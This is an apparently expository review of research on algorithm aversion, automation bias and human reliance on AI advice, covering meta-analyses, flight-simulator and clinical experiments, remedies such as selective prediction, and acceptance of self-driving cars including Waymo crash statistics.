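The same attitude can also look like appreciation or aversion depending on how researchers measure reliance. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's a weight of 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation. But both weights are below 0.5, so their final estimate is closer to their own first guess than to the advice in either case. If they had to bet on either their own estimate or the algorithm's, they might well choose their own, and a researcher could count this as aversion.

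People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on machines too little. In the experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one of 314 earlier participants, and the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. The ideal weight is 0.5 for the single person's advice and nearly 1 for the algorithm's, because in the second case the participant's own guess is only one among 315. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to the person, but they fell short of the ideal by 0.66 with the algorithm and by 0.26 with the person. Similarly, participants in the signal detection experiments wasted more of the aid's value when the aid was better.

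### The type of task

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argue that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends on how objective the task seems. An objective task involves measurable facts, while a subjective one is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. According to *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for marketers of six experiments, people believe that machines share human logic but not human feeling. They therefore expect an algorithm to be better than a human expert at giving directions and worse at recommending a romantic partner.

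One experiment ran four Facebook ads offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked on the ad for human dating advice much more often than the ad for algorithmic dating advice, but they clicked on the two ads for financial advice at similar rates. Facebook's system selects who sees each ad, so the audiences may have differed.

In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index, and only the description of the task varied. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that they depend on feelings and intuition. Those who read about feelings and intuition relied on the algorithm less, unless they had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) also describes a further Facebook experiment,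 in which an ad for algorithmic dating advice attracted more clicks when it said that objective data are the best way to choose a date.

These results seem to conflict with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants gave an algorithm more weight even when they predicted romantic attraction. But the tasks were different. Logg and colleagues asked participants to estimate one stranger's opinion of another on a scale from 1 to 100, while the Facebook users were considering advice about their own love lives. People may accept a machine's judgement about romance in general but doubt that it can understand them personally.

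### Capability and personal treatment

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, developed this idea into a theory and tested it on 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. People preferred AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37) and humans elsewhere (*d* = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37).

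MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to prefer an AI's forecast of a product's sales, which meets both conditions. Although an AI can match people at diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, they are reluctant to let it do either because they want an answer that fits them as individuals. They also don't want an AI to run an experiment with human participants, which isn't a very personal task, because they doubt it can do this competently.

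In a supplement, Qin and colleagues report results for each combination of the two conditions. The table gives their results for the 406 effects left after they removed eight outliers. The last column shows the range in which about 80% of comparisons of that kind should fall.

| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Effects | Average *d* | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
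| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

If the effects follow a bell curve, about one comparison in five should favour the human even in the top row. The averages also depend somewhat on the cutoff between high and low ratings. When Qin and colleagues split both ratings at the median, the top row's average fell to 0.20 and the others ranged from −0.36 to −0.70.

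People unsurprisingly prefer an AI they consider more capable. The claim that they reject such an AI when the task is personal is more interesting, and it rests on the 27 effects in the second row. The median split also supports it, since it puts 56 effects in that group and they still average −0.36. Publication bias is harder to rule out. For personal tasks where the AI seemed more capable, published studies were more favourable to AI than unpublished ones by about 0.8. For personal tasks that seemed beyond the AI's abilities, they were less favourable by about the same amount.

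The two conditions are also based on ratings by outside coders, who judged 93 kinds of decision for the AI's capability and the need for personal treatment. The participants in the original studies did not give these ratings, so the analysis shows which kinds of task go with a preference for AI, but not that participants preferred it for those reasons. People can also see the same task differently. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may consider CV screening impersonal, while an applicant considers it very personal.

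The 163 studies include those by Dzindolet, Dietvorst, Logg and Castelo and their colleagues, so the analysis doesn't independently confirm their findings. Qin and colleagues also tested whether the contrast between logic and feeling explains people's preferences better than their own two conditions do. They asked 13 coders to rate how analytical and how emotional each kind of decision was. When they used these ratings in place of one or both conditions, no combination significantly predicted a preference for AI. Where the AI seemed more capable, people were no more averse to it in emotional tasks (*d* = 0.18) than in unemotional ones (*d* = 0.07).

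### The average preference for humans

A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and also found that consumers had a small average preference for humans over AI (*d* = −0.21). Zehnle and colleagues' online repository of data and code contains more detailed results, and its headline figures match those in the article.

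The average is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of −0.29 to −0.14, but it is a poor guide to any particular case. The 95% *prediction interval*, which shows where a new comparison would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. That range includes both strong aversion and strong appreciation. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the machine.

The average was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. Experts were the alternative in about four fifths of the comparisons, which helps to explain why the overall average is negative. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, so their opposite finding is less surprising.

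Responses also depended on what participants were told about the machine's performance. The average was −0.53 when they learned that the machine was worse than the human, −0.23 when the two were equal and −0.11 when the machine was better. The last figure isn't significantly different from zero, but it comes from only 35 effects and is compatible with anything from mild aversion (about −0.3) to slight appreciation (about 0.1). If people cared only about performance, they should clearly prefer the better machine, and the figure would be higher. Some of these 35 effects may concern tasks that people consider personal, in Qin and colleagues' terms.

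Whether a task was objective or subjective made little difference in this analysis. The average was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Castelo and colleagues showed that describing a task as more objective can change how people respond, but neither meta-analysis found that this kind of distinction explains much of the variation between studies.

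Most of these studies measured what people thought or felt after reading a description. Nine in ten presented the AI only in text, and only about one in eight gave participants a material incentive to answer truthfully. According to the article, aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the individual comparisons in the repository offer little support for this. Aversion was slightly weaker in studies that measured actual behaviour or gave participants such an incentive, but slightly stronger in field settings and in studies that showed more than text. None of these differences was significant.

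### Why the two analyses disagree about robots

Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. Zehnle and colleagues found the reverse, with an average of −0.83 for robots, −0.24 for algorithms and −0.22 for AI assistants.

The most likely reason is that the two teams looked at different robots. Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 effects for robots, 3% of their total. Qin and colleagues included several studies of service robots in places such as hotels and takeaway restaurants, and MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) uses restaurant robots as its example of AI that people can see and touch. A guest who is happy for a robot to bring dinner may not want one to make a decision about them. The teams also sorted the studies differently. Qin and colleagues recorded whether the AI was a physical robot, while Zehnle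 and colleagues grouped the effects by the label for the AI.

Both explanations are inferences from the lists of studies and the coding rules. To test whether a body itself changes people's preferences, researchers would need to offer the same service from a person, a robot and a program without a body, and tell participants that all three perform equally well.

The analyses agree more closely about the effect of experimental design. Both found that people were more averse to AI when each participant judged both the human and the machine than when separate groups judged each. In Zehnle and colleagues' repository, the averages are −0.38 and −0.19, respectively. Seeing the alternative may remind people of what they would lose by giving up the human, though it did not turn students against the machine when they chose between advisers in a study by Logg and colleagues.

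Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation in countries with low unemployment. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), their co-author Jackson Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. That is plausible, but these countries differ from others in many ways, and comparing countries can't show which difference explains the result.

### Change over time

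Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has weakened. Their repository gives these averages by the year in which studies appeared:

| Published | All responses | Judgements of ability and performance | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no figure |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

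Aversion stayed about the same until 2019 and then dropped sharply. The figures from before 2010 come from only 14 effects, so the early differences are unreliable.

People's opinions of AI's abilities improved the most. In the latest studies, people rated those abilities about the same as a human's, but their feelings and behaviour still slightly favoured the human.

The decline could mean that people have become used to AI or that AI has improved. It may also reflect changes in the research, since the later experiments involved different products, tasks and methods. A firmer test would repeat an old experiment unchanged with new participants.

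### Advice from current systems

The newest studies in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis appeared in 2023, and the newest in Qin and colleagues' analysis in 2022. Most participants had therefore never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which can answer almost any question in fluent prose.

General attitudes still favour humans. In *Me vs. the machine?*, a 2025 study, 283 people said whether they would prefer advice from an AI or a human on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 62.9. They preferred the AI only for technology and software (46.1), and preferred a human most strongly for dating and relationships. The effect is large (*d* = 0.74), but it measures how far the average was from the middle of the scale, relative to how much individual participants' averages varied, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the meta-analyses. Participants answered without seeing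 any advice.

When people read actual responses, they can prefer the AI's even on a matter as personal as compassion. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also from 2025, reports four experiments with 556 people in total. In all four, participants rated the AI's responses as more compassionate than those of human experts and preferred them. Some participants knew which responses came from the AI, and others did not.

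The first study concerned the source alone, while in the second, people could prefer the AI because it wrote better answers. Someone who would rather have a human's advice in principle may still choose the AI's response after reading both. The people who judged compassion were also outsiders, not the people in distress. The personal treatment that Qin and colleagues consider so important may matter less to someone reading a reply meant for another person.

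To separate the effect of the source from that of the content, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the label, as Logg and colleagues did. Such comparisons have produced mixed results. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) concludes from recent research that people use advice from artificial advisers as much as advice from human ones. This finding shows neither appreciation nor aversion, and it does not establish whether people should have followed the advice.

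## Automation bias: accepting a machine's wrong answer

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as using a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001). A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one does no harm as long as the machine is right. People can detect it only when the machine is wrong and the person using it could have found that out.

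The students in the soldier-detection study could check the aid's answer only against their memory of a photograph they had seen for less than a second. If the aid was accurate enough, they were right to follow it, even though this meant repeating most of its mistakes. But a pilot whose gauges contradict a warning can discover the error by glancing at them. The best evidence for automation bias therefore comes from experiments in which participants could easily have checked the machine's answer.

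Researchers use the word *complacency* for poor monitoring of a system that runs by itself. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were complacent in this sense, since they let a faulty navigation system steer the ship for a day without noticing the fault. Researchers differ on how to separate complacency from automation bias. Skitka counts a failure to notice a problem as automation bias if a machine should have flagged it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias.

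### Omission and commission errors in a simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) reported that it involved 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what is very likely the same experiment.

The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched a map and four gauges, and had to respond whenever their aircraft passed certain points on the map or a gauge entered a red zone. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total.

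Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert, and a student who did nothing made an *omission error*. On the other six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map, and a student who followed it made a *commission error*. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

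| What the aid did | Events | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting the other unaided scores from their total. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none, and nine followed all six.

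The aid still improved the overall score. Its users got about 11 more events right when it worked and about 6 fewer right when it failed. The students would have been better off without it if mistakes made when it failed had been more than 1.8 times as serious as the others. Such mistakes may well be that serious in a cockpit, since an alarm that fails to sound can matter far more than a slow response to a routine prompt.

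The commission errors are a clear case of misuse, because students could have avoided them by checking the right gauge before pressing the button. Omission errors are harder to avoid, because catching an unannounced event means watching everything all the time. But the unaided students did watch everything, and their joystick tracking was not significantly worse, so any attention the aid saved did not measurably improve its users' tracking.

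High expectations of machines can't explain these errors. After the flights, students estimated that the aid's instructions had been right about 82% of the time; the true figure was 94%. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong, yet they sided with the aid over the gauges about two times in three. If 18% of instructions are wrong, checking each one is worthwhile whenever making a mistake is more than about five and a half times as bad as having to do a check. Checking took very little effort because the gauges were on the same screen.

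The participants were students earning course credit, so they may not have cared much about the result. But in another simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not act on such an alert alone. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. So asking experts how they use a machine is a poor way to find out whether they check it.

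### Watching a machine that runs by itself

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) examined when people stop monitoring an automated system. Forty participants used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

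After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

People missed failures when manual tasks competed for their attention. Simple laziness doesn't fit this pattern, since people with nothing else to do had the most opportunity to let their minds wander. Missing a few may even be sensible, because someone with two other jobs should check a dependable system only now and then, and will miss some failures in between. To show that a person is complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often they ought to check and show that they checked less often than that, rather than just count missed failures.

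Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention is central. A complacent operator doesn't look at the instruments, while someone with automation bias may look at them without taking in what contradicts the machine. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and practice does not remove them.

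Later research has weakened the link between automation bias and multitasking. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the bias also appears when people have only one task, and it is stronger when the machine's answer is harder to check. Doctors reading a scan, for example, may have no other task, but they can't quickly verify a diagnosis.

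### Effort, authority and responsibility

Mosier and Skitka proposed that people may rely too much on machines because they want to save mental effort, treat the machine as an authority, or feel less responsible when a machine shares the work.

Effort is the best-supported explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. This fits the monitoring experiments, where people stopped catching failures when they had other things to do. But effort doesn't fully explain the errors in Skitka's flights, where checking took only a glance.

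The evidence for authority is more mixed. In the labelling experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. In the flight experiment, students who believed the aid made them more accurate obeyed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), while those who thought it gave more bad instructions obeyed fewer (−0.44). So students' opinions of the aid mattered, although their average opinion was too low to justify obeying it as they did.

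However, a machine may have no more authority than a human adviser. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to go along with advice. The flight experiment can't separate the two, because it had no human adviser. The students chose between two machine outputs, an instruction and a gauge reading, and favoured the instruction.

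The main evidence for the responsibility explanation is another correlation. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they were asked after the flights, so a student who had let the aid monitor the gauges for any reason could truthfully agree.

Skitka also compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. A second person might catch more errors, or each partner might leave the checking to the other. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students flying alone. But the co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems, so they couldn't watch the instruments for the whole flight.

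### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding on a breast scan is. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

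| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right on all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Wrong suggestions clearly misled all three groups, and experience only partly protected them. But someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The less experienced radiologists did worse than that because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. These figures don't show that those radiologists gave the suggestions too much weight. Showing that would require knowing how they rated similar images without suggestions.

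*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites three more recent experiments with clinicians that agree with Dratsch's result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than when they worked unaided.

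A simulation from September 2026 gives a better idea of how often people agree with a machine's mistake because they saw it, rather than because they made the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, the doctors saw an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses as they talked. In the rest, the assistant still made suggestions, but the doctors never saw them. The assistant's errors were its own, as the researchers didn't plant any.

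When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So about 70% of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway, because the same cases led doctors and software to the same wrong diagnosis. The 17-point difference may reflect the assistant's influence, but it was not statistically significant (p = .09), and a study with only 13 doctors could easily miss a real effect.

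Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. The doctors gave up to three answers, and these included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and didn't let the doctors look anything up in either condition, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic may be smaller. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer systems may make different mistakes.

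In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their accuracy improved on average, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

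In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. But a rational person would also give roughly equal weight to an independent adviser of similar skill. The 7% is better evidence of harm, but it should be compared with the cases in which the AI corrected a wrong answer. Average accuracy rose, which suggests that the benefits were larger.

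Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. It didn't make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Other research has mixed findings on whether people in a hurry rely on machines more or less.

Experts with more years of practice, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Their deference is partly reasonable, because people who are less accurate on their own should defer more to a good aid. It becomes dangerous when the aid is poor or when the junior doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes.

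### What remedies achieve and what they cost

In Skitka's experiment with single students and pairs, telling participants that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, rather than that they *could*, did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Nor did showing some participants the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Teaching people about automation bias worked better. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. They obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Perhaps seeing an instruction reminded them that it could be wrong, while nothing on the screen reminded them to look for events the aid had missed. Skitka counted only errors on the events where the aid failed, so the results don't show whether the training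 also made students ignore correct instructions.

Another remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with airline pilots in a simulator, but imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who themselves felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that a manager could get the same result with a new rule. Other research from Skitka's group did find fewer errors when experimenters held people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

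Designers can also ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the person must then do the whole task every time, so the machine saves no work. Cusacovich and colleagues found that their assistant lengthened consultations by 10.7% even without this step. Deciding first may also lead to the opposite error, since people who have already made an estimate tend to give good advice too little weight.

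Someone who gives a very reliable aid's answers half the ideal weight repeats fewer of its mistakes but is right less often overall. A remedy with this effect would look successful if researchers counted only how often people accept wrong advice.

Explaining the machine's answer can increase over-reliance, perhaps because a fluent reason makes a wrong answer more convincing. But *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, an AI gives a doctor something to check when it points to the sentence in a patient's record behind its conclusion, but not when it describes a pattern in thousands of earlier patients.

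A different approach is *selective prediction*, in which the machine gives no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Seeing the AI's predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among the 181 who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and by 9 points among the 78 who had. When the AI withheld some of its predictions, the experienced users recovered all 9 points, but the others recovered only 3.

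Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more real problems. The share they missed was higher than when they worked alone, by 13 percentage points among those new to decision support and by 2 among experienced users. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would resemble the omission errors in Skitka's flights. In screening for a serious disease, these extra misses could do more harm than withholding predictions prevents.

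### How one person can show both tendencies

Suppose a radiologist sees an AI miss an obvious tumour and votes against letting it read scans by itself. A month later, on a busy afternoon, she accepts twenty of its ratings in a row while barely looking at the images. She has shown algorithm aversion and then automation bias, though her opinion of the AI may not have changed. Most research on the two tendencies comes from separate experiments with different people, so the idea that one person can show both this way is an inference from what those experiments have in common.

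One difference is the timing of the advice. In the soldier-detection experiments, the students who refused the aid had already given their own answers. The radiologist sees the rating before she has formed a view, and accepting it is easier than starting again. Workload is another difference. People in the forecasting experiments had one task and plenty of time to compare two records, whereas Skitka's students had to hold a joystick steady while the instructions arrived.

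People also notice a machine's errors far more in some settings than in others. The model's errors were obvious to Dietvorst's participants, but someone who accepts a machine's answers without checking may never discover that any were wrong. If an aid gives six wrong instructions and its user checks a random tenth of all instructions, there is a 53% chance that the user catches none of the six and so has no reason to start checking more. But hidden errors can't be the full explanation, because Skitka's students knew the aid made mistakes and even overestimated how many. A busy person can know that a machine is sometimes wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

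People may also stick to an arrangement once they have made it. Lee and Moray expected operators in the simulated juice plant to take back control after the automation failed, but Dzindolet and colleagues report that the operators rarely did so within a session. Some generally preferred to run the plant by hand and others to leave it to the machine. Dietvorst's participants had no existing arrangement to keep and had to choose just after seeing the errors.

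Finally, the two kinds of experiment differ in what people give up. Someone who bets on an algorithm openly hands it the decision, while a doctor who follows a recommendation still signs the report and remains formally in charge, even if she has left the judgement to the machine. People can therefore refuse to give a machine authority and still adopt nearly everything it recommends. Holding them more strictly responsible may lead them to check more, but it also gives them a reason to override good advice, as the workers in Weitzner's model do to look skilled.

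## Human drivers and automated drivers

Cars without a human driver now carry passengers in several American cities, so people there can choose between a human driver and a machine. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that many will choose the human even after learning that the machine drives better, but this is largely an inference from other tasks. In that research, people saw how two forecasters, or two observers of photographs, had performed and then bet on one of them. Researchers studying driving have mostly told people how safe a car is, or asked how safe it would have to be.

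In their meta-analysis, Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of *d* = −0.80 for transport, the strongest aversion to machines in any field they covered. But this average comes from only seven of the 440 effects, none from a study published after 2023. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.1, so the true average could be close to the mild aversion that people show in other fields.

### When people know how safe the car is

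Liu, Wang and Vincent came closest to a direct test in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. They asked 273 students at a South Korean university to imagine taking a taxi. Some read that a human would drive, and others that the taxi would drive itself. Both descriptions put the taxi's safety at the average for all human drivers. A further 120 students read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The table shows each group's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

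| Rating | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |

Students trusted a self-driving taxi less than an equally safe human-driven one and were less willing to ride in it. The differences, calculated from the published test statistics, are about *d* = −0.48 for trust and *d* = −0.64 for willingness to ride. An online survey of 292 students in China found a similar gap in trust.

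When the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the human driver, only ratings of fear still differed significantly between the two. Liu and colleagues conclude that people find them about equally acceptable at that level of safety. The gap in willingness to ride was about −0.14, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.1, so the estimate is imprecise. Even so, these students showed no clear preference for the safer taxi, although someone who cared only about arriving safely should have preferred it.

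Fear seems to explain more of the reluctance to ride than distrust does. At equal safety, willingness to ride was about 1.5 points lower for the self-driving taxi. Liu and colleagues' statistical analysis links about 1.2 points of this gap to fear and dread and 0.4 to lower trust. The students gave all these ratings together, so the analysis can't prove that fear made them reluctant. But it suggests that Dzindolet and colleagues' theory of perceived utility, in which people compare how reliable they think the two options are, leaves out the fear that passengers can feel even when they believe the safety figure.

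The students gave ratings rather than making choices, and each rated only one taxi. They learned about its safety from a brief description, not from a record of its driving. They may have doubted that description when it concerned a technology they had never used, whereas they knew roughly how an average human drives. So lower trust at the same stated level of safety isn't necessarily a prejudice against machines.

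### How much safer people want the car to be

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much safer than human drivers a self-driving car must be before people accept it. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls in South Korea and China, and showed them a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. One group rated these as risks of human driving, and the other as risks of self-driving cars. From these ratings, the researchers worked out the highest risk that a given share of people would accept for each kind of driving.

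Half of the Koreans would accept 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only about 0.22 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.5. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. It was lower for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and property damage (3.5 in both). The usual summary, that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, therefore applies mainly to deaths.

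The Chinese figures for deaths come from an earlier survey. In an interview about it, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the research team cautioned that a single survey was not conclusive. The Korean survey was a new test and produced a similar result.

However, people put up with much larger risks than they call acceptable. South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half of the Koreans surveyed would accept from human drivers. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half would accept. People in both countries still travel by road. Someone who calls the risk of a self-driving car unacceptable in a survey might still ride in one if it were cheap and convenient.

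In the first survey for *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked half of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. They asked the other half the same question about a human driver for a service like Uber. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

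Shariff and colleagues proposed that people demand so much of self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. When they asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, the median answer was 66%. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of Americans. In both surveys, people who rated themselves more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars.

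The first of these answers is more plausible than it looks, because a few bad drivers can raise the average number of crashes. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash each over some period, and the other 10 have nine each. The average is 1.8, so 90 of the drivers are safer than average, and if everyone drove as they do, crashes would fall by 44%. A self-driving car that was 10% safer than average would have 1.62 crashes, so those 90 drivers would be right to think it less safe than they are. The answers to the second survey are harder to defend, because only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver.

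The example also complicates a well-known argument for introducing self-driving cars early. In a 2017 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Groves estimated that allowing the cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they are nearly perfect. But the benefit depends on who uses the cars. If crashes were distributed as in the example, a careful driver who switched early would be worse off, while a dangerous one would be much better off.

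If overconfidence causes people's high safety demands, correcting it should reduce them. Shariff and colleagues tested this with 1,925 people, half of whom first read that most people wrongly consider themselves better than average. On average, this half placed themselves at the 61st percentile of safety, and the others placed themselves at the 73rd. Those who had read the correction also demanded less safety of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Overall, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

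So the link between self-ratings and demands in the earlier surveys may have another cause, such as some people choosing high numbers whenever they answer on a slider. The result also fits poorly with perceived utility, since a person who thinks less of their own driving should find a machine more attractive. But the question was about taking a taxi, where the obvious alternative is another human driver.

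Some people held self-driving cars to a lower standard than human drivers. In the second survey, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked last for safety, while only one said the same of a human driver. Shariff and colleagues suggest that these 19 were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology whatever its safety record.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows the crash rates per million miles that Waymo reports, regardless of who was at fault.

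| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily have made a count as small as three higher or lower, but if we treat the human benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction still runs from about 85% to 99%.

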